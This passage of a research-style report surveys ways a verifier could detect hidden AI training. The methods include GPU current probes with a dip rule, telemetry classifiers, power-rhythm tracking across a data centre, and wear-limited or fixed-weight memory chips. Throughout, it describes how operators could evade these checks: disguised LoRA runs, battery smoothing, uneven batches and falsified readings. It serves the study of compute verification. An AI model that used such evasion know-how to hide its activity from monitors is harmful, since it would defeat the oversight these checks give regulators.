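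Unfamiliar disguises reduced detection more than unfamiliar models did. Without the added rule, a detector trained on all four disguises but not on the model being tested detected 86–100% of the disguised LoRA runs.

### Measuring the dip

Disguised LoRA training is hard to detect because the optimizer step takes up only about 50 milliseconds of the five-second recording, or 1%, so it hardly changes statistics computed over the whole recording. An added rule looks for a single short dip instead.

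The software first divides the recording into 10,000 slices of half a millisecond and measures the strength of the signal in each. It then averages these values over every stretch of 20 milliseconds and finds the lowest average:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median of all slices)

If the signal stays level, the dip depth is close to zero. If the median is 10 and the lowest average is 3.2, the dip depth is 0.68, which is the typical value in the disguised LoRA recordings. The rule requires the depth to exceed a threshold between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on which detector the rule supplements.

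An idle GPU can also produce a dip, so as a second condition, the rule requires more than half of the signal around the lowest point to lie below 10,000 cycles per second. The optimizer step meets this condition, while an idle GPU produces mostly high-frequency noise. If a recording meets both conditions, the rule changes its label from inference to training.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth just high enough that the rule didn't relabel any of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, so the lack of new false alarms in those recordings isn't evidence that the rule would cause none elsewhere. When they set the depth using some recordings and tested the rule on others, it caused new false alarms.

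### Prefill, decode and a second experiment

The inference recordings contain prefill but no decode. Prefill is a demanding comparison because it closely resembles the forward pass of training. But decode, like the optimizer step, is limited by memory bandwidth, so a server that switches between prefill and decode might also produce dips.

Power measurements from real servers do show such swings. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured GPU power every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. Prefill drew high power for short periods, and decode drew lower power for longer periods. When a server handled a constant number of similar requests, many of them finished together and the pattern repeated. The measurements were too infrequent to show whether decode would trigger the dip rule.

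Kimpson tested decode directly in November 2026, using the same types of GPU and probe. He first rebuilt the two detectors from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and reached 91% accuracy, below the original 97%. He then applied them, without the dip rule, to new recordings of a small model with 168 million parameters. The table shows the share of five-second windows that each detector classified as training.

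| New recordings | Detector trained on ordinary recordings | Detector also trained on all four disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference on the same GPU, two runs with pauses that held training to a set share | 100% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference on the same GPU, one run without pauses | 0% | 100% |

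Decode caused no false alarms. But the detector that found the hidden training in all three runs also classified every window of prefill as training, so an operator with dedicated prefill servers would always be suspected of training. The new model is far smaller than those in the original experiment, which may partly explain these false alarms.

Kimpson's own detector learns only what the declared work looks like (here decode, prefill and an idle GPU) and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing disguised training. When he inserted 188 periods of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into declared inference, it detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the GPU was active for only half an hour of that time.

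An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be a physics simulation rather than training. The detector also depends on honest reference recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one of the disguised runs completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the reference recordings and test the detector regularly with real training.

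Both experiments used a single GPU, but large runs split the optimizer's work across many chips. If 64 chips share the example's update, each moves only 3.5 GB, which takes less than a millisecond instead of 47. That is much shorter than the 20-millisecond window the dip rule averages over. The chips would also have to exchange gradients and new weights over the network, which could cause a separate quiet period, but nobody has tested the probe on such a run.

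### Nine standard readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used no extra hardware in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded the nine standard GPU readings mentioned earlier, which include power, temperature and clock speeds but don't separate memory reads from writes. According to NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* documentation, each memory utilization reading covers between a sixth of a second and a full second. A 47-millisecond optimizer step can't stand out as a separate event in such data.

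The classifier had to rely on patterns over longer periods, such as how regularly power varies and how it changes along with memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised. With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate in cross-validation on pooled data from all nine GPU models.

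It wrongly flagged 3.1% of the windows that contained no training. If that rate held in a data center with 10,000 chips that only serve models, about 300 would be wrongly flagged at any moment. A verifier would have to wait for repeated alarms or look for other evidence.

For each family of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari also trained a classifier on all the other families and tested it on the one left out.

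| Kind of training | Detected |
|---|---|
| Gradient accumulation | 100% |
| Disguised training on several GPUs at once | 99.6–100% |
| All disguises outside the insider tests, on average | 95.2% |
| Training mixed with inference | 87.3% |
| Hardest LoRA case | 42.6% |

The LoRA figure comes from the insider tests, in which the disguises were based on knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected all further examples of that disguise.

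Both studies found disguised LoRA training the hardest to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute their better results to the probe's faster sampling, which lets a verifier look for one short dip. But the two studies used different models, disguises and recording times, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested a simpler approach, which compares how much arithmetic a chip does with how much data it moves to and from memory. Of 286 inference settings, 101 fell within the range of training. Prefill with GPT-2 matched training almost exactly. This agrees with the earlier finding that total memory traffic is a poor way to distinguish prefill from training.

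They expect energy use to be harder to disguise. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens should take about three times as much energy as running inference on them. That helps only if the verifier knows how much inference the chip was supposed to do and how much energy that inference should have used.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computation an operator could hide from a verifier who measures only power. The operator controls the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which affect the energy per operation. In the worst case, based on measurements of A100 GPUs, the power readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because some number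 formats run faster than the declared one. If the verifier could repeat the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9%. Total energy is therefore weak evidence unless the verifier can also check the declared work.

The larger problem with standard GPU readings is that the operator's software reports them and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this, but their data also show how an outside meter could help. On one desktop computer, they compared the GPU's reported power with the power drawn at the wall socket. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguises, because these kept the CPU busy.

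### The rhythm of a data center

A probe on every GPU would be expensive, so a verifier might prefer one meter for a whole building. In a large synchronized run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange gradients together, and their power draw falls during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting the power grid from these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a training iteration.

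In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated how well a verifier could detect this rhythm. They wrote their own power model for inference and took the one for training from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In the training model, power rises and falls about once a second and drops by roughly 30% during the exchange.

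The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because a slow chip or a congested network can delay everyone. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm wandered moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar, called a Viterbi tracker, that follows a changing frequency:

1. The software cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
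2. For each piece, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second and compares each with the median. The logarithm of that ratio is the frequency's contrast.
3. It chooses one frequency in each piece so that the total contrast is as high as possible, but subtracts a point for every step up or down from one piece to the next.

The final score is

V = (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps) / 36

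Training produces one strong frequency that moves slowly, so the score is high. Inference spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies, and a path loses points each time it jumps between them. In the simulation, a threshold of about 0.91 gave false alarms in 1% of inference windows. The tracker detected every training run with a steady or moderately wandering rhythm, and 96% of those with the most erratic rhythm.

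The meter can be slow, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, the rate Rahman and Tajdari used. Equipment between the chips and the meter must not filter out the rhythm.

Of eight ways to hide the rhythm of optimizer steps, only extreme variation in the amount of work between steps was effective. Its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows without reducing the number of tokens processed per second. But uneven batches make training less efficient, for much the same reason that batches above the critical size do. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, reaching the same loss took 93% more compute, or 81% more after adjusting the optimizer's settings. Another form hid 55% of windows and required 267% more compute.

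Real runs last much longer than five minutes, so the verifier gets many chances to detect them. But a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the scores of successive windows until the evidence was strong enough for an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day, this method detected 87% of the most strongly disguised runs within 24 hours. Some of the remaining runs would probably have escaped detection no matter how long the verifier watched.

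No one has yet tested the tracker on a real data center. It may not work there, because the large runs described earlier take steps less often than the simulated ones. Trinity took a step every 22.5 seconds at its larger batch size, and Llama 3.1 405B took one about every six seconds. Both rates are below the lowest frequency the tracker searches, one step every 3.3 seconds. Communication between micro-batches could create a faster rhythm, but the simulation keeps power high until the last micro-batch is finished. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces of the recording.

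An operator could also use batteries to keep the metered load constant, charging them while the chips exchange gradients and discharging them while the chips compute. *EasyRider* and similar projects smooth out power swings to protect the grid, so honest operators also have a reason to install such equipment. If batteries are installed, the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or one on the batteries.

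### What these signals owe to weight writes

These methods detect the work of training, but they don't measure whether it has a lasting effect on the weights. In some of his H200 recordings, Kimpson had the GPU train normally but discard every update, and his detector flagged every window, just as it did for real training. Kimpson and colleagues got the same result in their simulation, but this was certain in advance because their model gives both kinds of training the same power pattern. An operator has little reason to train with discarded updates.

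The dip during the optimizer step is only partly due to memory traffic. When the optimizer updates all 8 billion weights, reading and writing the data takes at least 47 milliseconds, which is long enough to explain a clear dip. For a rank-16 adapter on the same model, the chip moves only about 1.2 GB, which takes a quarter of a millisecond. Yet the typical dip in the disguised LoRA recordings lowered a 20-millisecond average by 68%, so the quiet period must have lasted at least 14 milliseconds. The chip probably spent most of that time waiting for software to start many small operations. If so, the dip's length depends on how efficient the software is, and the rule might fail with a faster optimizer.

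Efficient software may also remove the separate optimizer step from honest training. *FORGE* merges the backward pass and optimizer, which cut a full training step on Llama 3.1 8B with 512 tokens from 167 milliseconds to 110. The weights change as much as before, but the long quiet period should disappear, so a detector would have to recognize the backward pass instead.

The other two methods depend even less on weight writes. Standard GPU readings are too slow to isolate an optimizer step, and the rhythm in a data center's power draw comes mainly from chips waiting for each other's gradients. Some chips also receive new weights without doing any of the work these methods detect. A rollout server in reinforcement learning performs only prefill and decode, so its current should look like that of any other inference server, even if its weights change every few minutes.

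A verifier could learn more by combining a power probe with hash checks. If the current shows optimizer steps while the hash of the declared weights stays the same, the chip may be training an adapter or a second copy elsewhere in its memory. If the hash changes but the current shows only inference, the new weights probably came from a file or another chip, and the verifier would have to trace their source to find the training.

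## High-bandwidth flash: memory that wears out when weights are rewritten

The methods so far involve looking for weight writes on chips that can rewrite their memory without limit. Because servers rarely change their weights, some engineers want to build server chips with memory that is cheaper or denser than HBM but worse at writing. Some of this memory wears out after a limited number of writes, so frequent optimizer steps might ruin the chip or at least leave a physical trace. The engineers want to make serving cheaper, and using their designs to deter or detect training is an extrapolation from their work.

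### Managed-retention memory

Legtchenko and colleagues at Microsoft argue that HBM has better write performance than it needs. In *Storage Class Memory is Dead, All Hail Managed-Retention Memory* (2025), a workshop version of their paper, they estimate that weights and the KV cache each fill about half of a server's HBM.

One proposal is memory that keeps data for hours or days without power. DRAM has to refresh its contents constantly, while flash keeps data for ten years or more, which is longer than a server needs. Some newer technologies, such as phase-change memory and resistive RAM, could survive more writes if their makers gave up long retention.

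Legtchenko and colleagues calculate their read-write ratio of over 1,000 to 1 from the sizes of the data, not from measurements. They acknowledge that batching lowers the ratio but expect reads to dominate anyway. The ratio describes decode and leaves out activations, so it doesn't apply to a prefill server.

They also calculated how many writes the memory would have to survive in five years. Replacing the model every hour would rewrite the weights about 43,800 times, and replacing it every second would rewrite them 158 million times. They want memory that can handle such workloads, including the KV cache, and they rule out flash partly because it wears out too soon. The more writes their memory can survive, the less it would discourage training.

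### How flash reads and writes

Flash stores data as electric charge trapped in cells. Writing and erasing push charge through an insulating layer, which gradually damages the layer. The chip can write a single page, usually a few kilobytes, but to overwrite a page that already holds data, it must first erase the whole block of pages containing it. One round of writing and erasing is called a program-erase cycle. The most durable type, which stores one bit per cell, typically lasts about 100,000 cycles. After that, the manufacturer no longer guarantees that the block will keep its data intact.

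High-bandwidth flash puts stacks of flash dies next to the processor, much like HBM. Ma and Patterson give these approximate figures for one stack of each:

| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.6 terabytes per second | 1.6 terabytes per second |
| Delay before data arrives | microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
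| Write endurance | low | high |

Weights suit high-bandwidth flash because the chip reads them in large blocks and in a known order, so it can request each block in advance.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAccel*, simulated an H200 with six flash stacks, which together hold 1,152 GB. The stacks contain 4,608 planes, sections that can each read or write a page at the same time as the others. Reading a 4-kilobyte page takes 4 microseconds and writing one takes 75. The maximum speeds follow from these numbers:

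reading: 4,608 × 4,000 bytes / 4 microseconds = 4.6 terabytes per second

writing: 4,608 × 4,000 bytes / 75 microseconds = 245.8 GB per second

The chip could write weights fast enough for training. At 245.8 GB per second, it could replace the 16 GB of weights in the running example in 65 milliseconds. That is slower than an HBM chip, which takes about 3 milliseconds, but a large pretraining run rewrites its weights only once every few seconds or minutes. Wear may be a bigger problem than write speed.

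### How long the flash would last

If the chip writes new weights to the same blocks every time, each optimizer step uses up one cycle:

lifetime = number of cycles × time between steps

With a step every six seconds, 100,000 cycles last about seven days, compared with 69 days for a step every minute. A run like Trinity's, with 139,000 steps in 33 days, would reach the limit after about 24 days.

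Two things make the flash last much longer, the first of which is shorter retention. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reducing the required retention from three years to three days allowed up to 50 times as many cycles. They assume a tenfold increase, to 1 million cycles. Shorter retention would suit training particularly well, because the chip will replace the weights in six seconds.

The second is to spread the writes over the whole flash. Since flash can't overwrite a page in place, new data usually goes to different blocks anyway. The example's weights fill only 1/72 of the 1,152 GB, so the chip could use 72 sets of blocks in turn.

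| Time between rewrites | Same blocks, 100,000 cycles | Same blocks, 1 million cycles | All blocks in turn, 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 7 days | 69 days | 500 days |
| 20 seconds | 23 days | 231 days | 4.6 years |
| 1 minute | 69 days | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 22.4 minutes | 4.3 years | 43 years | 307 years |
| 1 hour | 11 years | 114 years | 821 years |

The 22.4-minute row matches the rollout servers in Yao and He's reinforcement learning run. Even in the worst case, the flash in those servers would last more than four years, about as long as operators might want to keep the chips.

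Large runs also divide the weights among many chips. Each of Trinity's chips held about 6 GB. Rewriting those 6 GB 139,000 times, with the writes spread over 1,152 GB of flash, would use about 720 cycles per block, less than 1% of the endurance. To wear out the flash in a week, a chip would have to rewrite all 1,152 GB every six seconds, which is close to its maximum write speed.

A verifier could try to prevent such spreading, but the current design gives the operator much of the control. *HBF Sucks?* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft industry specification has the host computer decide how to lay out data in the flash. Legtchenko and colleagues likewise suggest leaving wear management to software.

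### The dispute over the KV cache

Wear would be better evidence of training if servers that only run inference wrote very little to the flash. How much they would write depends on where they keep the KV cache, and the hardware papers disagree about that.

Ma and Patterson consider flash unsuitable for KV entries that the server writes for every request or token. They would use it for weights and for text collections that change slowly, such as a library of research papers.

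Wang and colleagues think the flash could also hold the KV cache. In their most write-heavy simulation, each GPU writes 988 MB of KV entries per second, or 148,570 terabytes in five years. With an endurance of 1 million cycles, the flash could take 1,125,000 terabytes of writes before wearing out. With the usual 100,000 cycles, it could take a tenth of that and would wear out in less than four years. Their conclusion for this workload therefore depends on the longer endurance they assume.

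*Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* is less optimistic. In most simulated cases, three years of KV writes pushed the flash far beyond 100,000 cycles. The wear was worse when GPUs produced more tokens per second, because every token adds an entry to the KV cache. The paper mentions shorter retention as a possible remedy but still calls for much more durable flash.

Li, Bian and colleagues used four records of real requests to Alibaba's Qwen models to simulate a server. The server moved older KV entries to high-bandwidth flash with the same software that today moves them to SSDs. Writes to the flash outnumbered reads for all four records, because the faster memory kept most of the entries that users needed again. They think better software could choose which entries are worth writing.

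*When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (An, Li and Du, 2026), the newest of these papers, describes a design that keeps the KV cache of active requests near the GPU. The design uses the flash mainly for weights, but also stores some KV entries there for later reuse.

If the optimists are right, a worn flash stack is poor evidence of training. Wang and colleagues calculate from DeepSeek's published figures that a GPU doing decode writes 26.9 terabytes of KV entries per day. Each of Trinity's chips wrote about 25 terabytes of new weights per day, so the two workloads would cause about the same total wear on the flash.

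If servers kept only weights in flash, a verifier could learn more from the number of times each block had been erased. These counts would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the write counters proposed for HBM, except that flash controllers commonly keep them already to manage wear.

### Training beside the flash

An operator can also avoid wear by keeping data that changes in ordinary HBM. Most of the proposed designs include some HBM, because servers need memory for activations and other short-lived data. *Towards Memory Specialization* proposes the same kind of mixture for computers in general, with one type of memory for data that rarely changes and another for data that changes often. It lists activations and gradients from training as good candidates for the second type.

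The next table shows how much training data for the 8-billion-parameter example would fit outside the flash. It leaves out activations, which also need space.

| Simulated design | Memory besides flash, per chip | Flash per chip | Training data that would fit outside the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlashAccel*, flash added to six HBM stacks | 141 GB | 1,152 GB | all of it (128 GB) |
| *FlashAccel*, one HBM stack left | 23.5 GB | 960 GB | one chip's share if eight chips divide it (16 GB) |
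| *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash*, one HBM stack left | 36 GB | 3,584 GB | one chip's share if four chips divide it (32 GB) |
| *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash*, no HBM | 0.32 GB | 4,096 GB | a rank-1 adapter (0.04 GB) |

In the first design, the operator could train exactly as on today's H200 without ever writing to the flash. The other designs would make full training harder, but they suit LoRA well because the main weights could stay in flash while the chip trains an adapter in the remaining memory. The extra capacity might even allow a larger main model.

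The chips with the most HBM may also sell best. An and colleagues compared adding flash to a GPU with replacing some of its existing memory. In the 178 cases where both versions could serve the workload, adding flash required fewer GPUs in 54 and replacing memory required fewer in only one. Wang and colleagues also found higher throughput when the chip kept all its HBM. In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash*, however, the design without HBM could serve batches 24% larger, on average, than the design with one HBM stack, for medium-length requests on eight GPUs. A chip without HBM would be harder to train on. But its advantage depends on flash durable enough for the KV cache, and more durable flash would also survive more optimizer steps.

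Wear matters least in short runs. The 3,500 steps in which the K2-Horizon team taught their model to handle longer texts would use 3.5% of 100,000 cycles, even if every step wrote to the same blocks. An operator could also accept the damage. If a chip wore out after 33 days instead of five years, the hardware would cost about 55 times as much per day of use. That would strongly deter a company, but perhaps not a government with an urgent reason to train. An operator with enough HBM, or enough flash to spread the writes, could avoid this cost.

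### Chips with weights fixed in the circuit

A more extreme design makes it physically impossible to change the main weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the HC1, a chip from the Canadian startup Taalas that runs only Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the running example. The factory builds the weights into the circuit as a kind of read-only memory, and the chip has no HBM. A single transistor stores four bits of weight data and performs the multiplication that uses them.

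Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives Taalas's figure of 16,960 tokens per second for its chip, about 48 times as fast as NVIDIA's GPUs. Compressing the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers somewhat reduces quality, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* (2026).

To change the model, Taalas has to alter two metal layers in the chip's design and manufacture new chips. The company says this takes two months from receiving the weights to having working cards. At that rate, a training run like Trinity's, which needs at least 53,000 steps, would take almost 9,000 years. A verifier who knew which model the factory had built into the chip wouldn't need to hash the main weights or count writes to them.

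But the HC1 also contains SRAM, fast memory that the chip can rewrite freely. The SRAM holds the KV cache and any adapters, and Taalas advertises LoRA fine-tuning as a way to keep the model flexible. SRAM usually uses six transistors per bit, so storing a rank-16 adapter in 16-bit numbers would take about 4 billion of the chip's 53 billion transistors, and a rank-1 adapter would take about 250 million.

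An operator could train the adapter on ordinary GPUs and then copy it to the HC1. In reinforcement learning, the HC1 might also serve as a very fast rollout server that receives a new version of the adapter after each update. This would be harder because the HC1's compressed weights would produce slightly different text from the version on the GPUs. Even small adapters can work well in reinforcement learning, so such a chip could still help train a better model, although nobody can change its main weights. A verifier would have to check the adapters and find the GPUs that produce them.

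### Products at the end of 2026

High-bandwidth flash is still at an early stage. The storage company SanDisk proposed it in early 2025, and the memory maker SK Hynix later joined in developing it. The draft specification for the base layer of the stack had reached version 0.7.0 by August 2026. Li, Bian and colleagues use a roadmap from the South Korean university KAIST that puts the first generation in 2028, the second in 2030 and the third in 2032. In the first generation, the flash takes all the space beside the processor, so the GPU uses GDDR7, a slower type of DRAM, instead of HBM. GDDR7 doesn't wear out from writing the way flash does, so an operator could also use it for training.

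The performance figures are therefore projections. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash* reports that two existing kinds of fast flash read 87 and 262 GB per second with 16 dies, far below the target of 1.6 TB per second for a stack. Its write speeds are assumptions because the expected speeds are not public. An and colleagues' November 2026 results also come from simulations.

Chips with fixed weights are further along. Taalas presented the HC1 in February 2026 with a working chatbot that anyone could try. The next generation is supposed to hold 20 billion parameters per chip, and a few tens of chips could run a model with trillions of parameters. AMD announced in August that it would buy Taalas, and it expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter if regulators approved (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).
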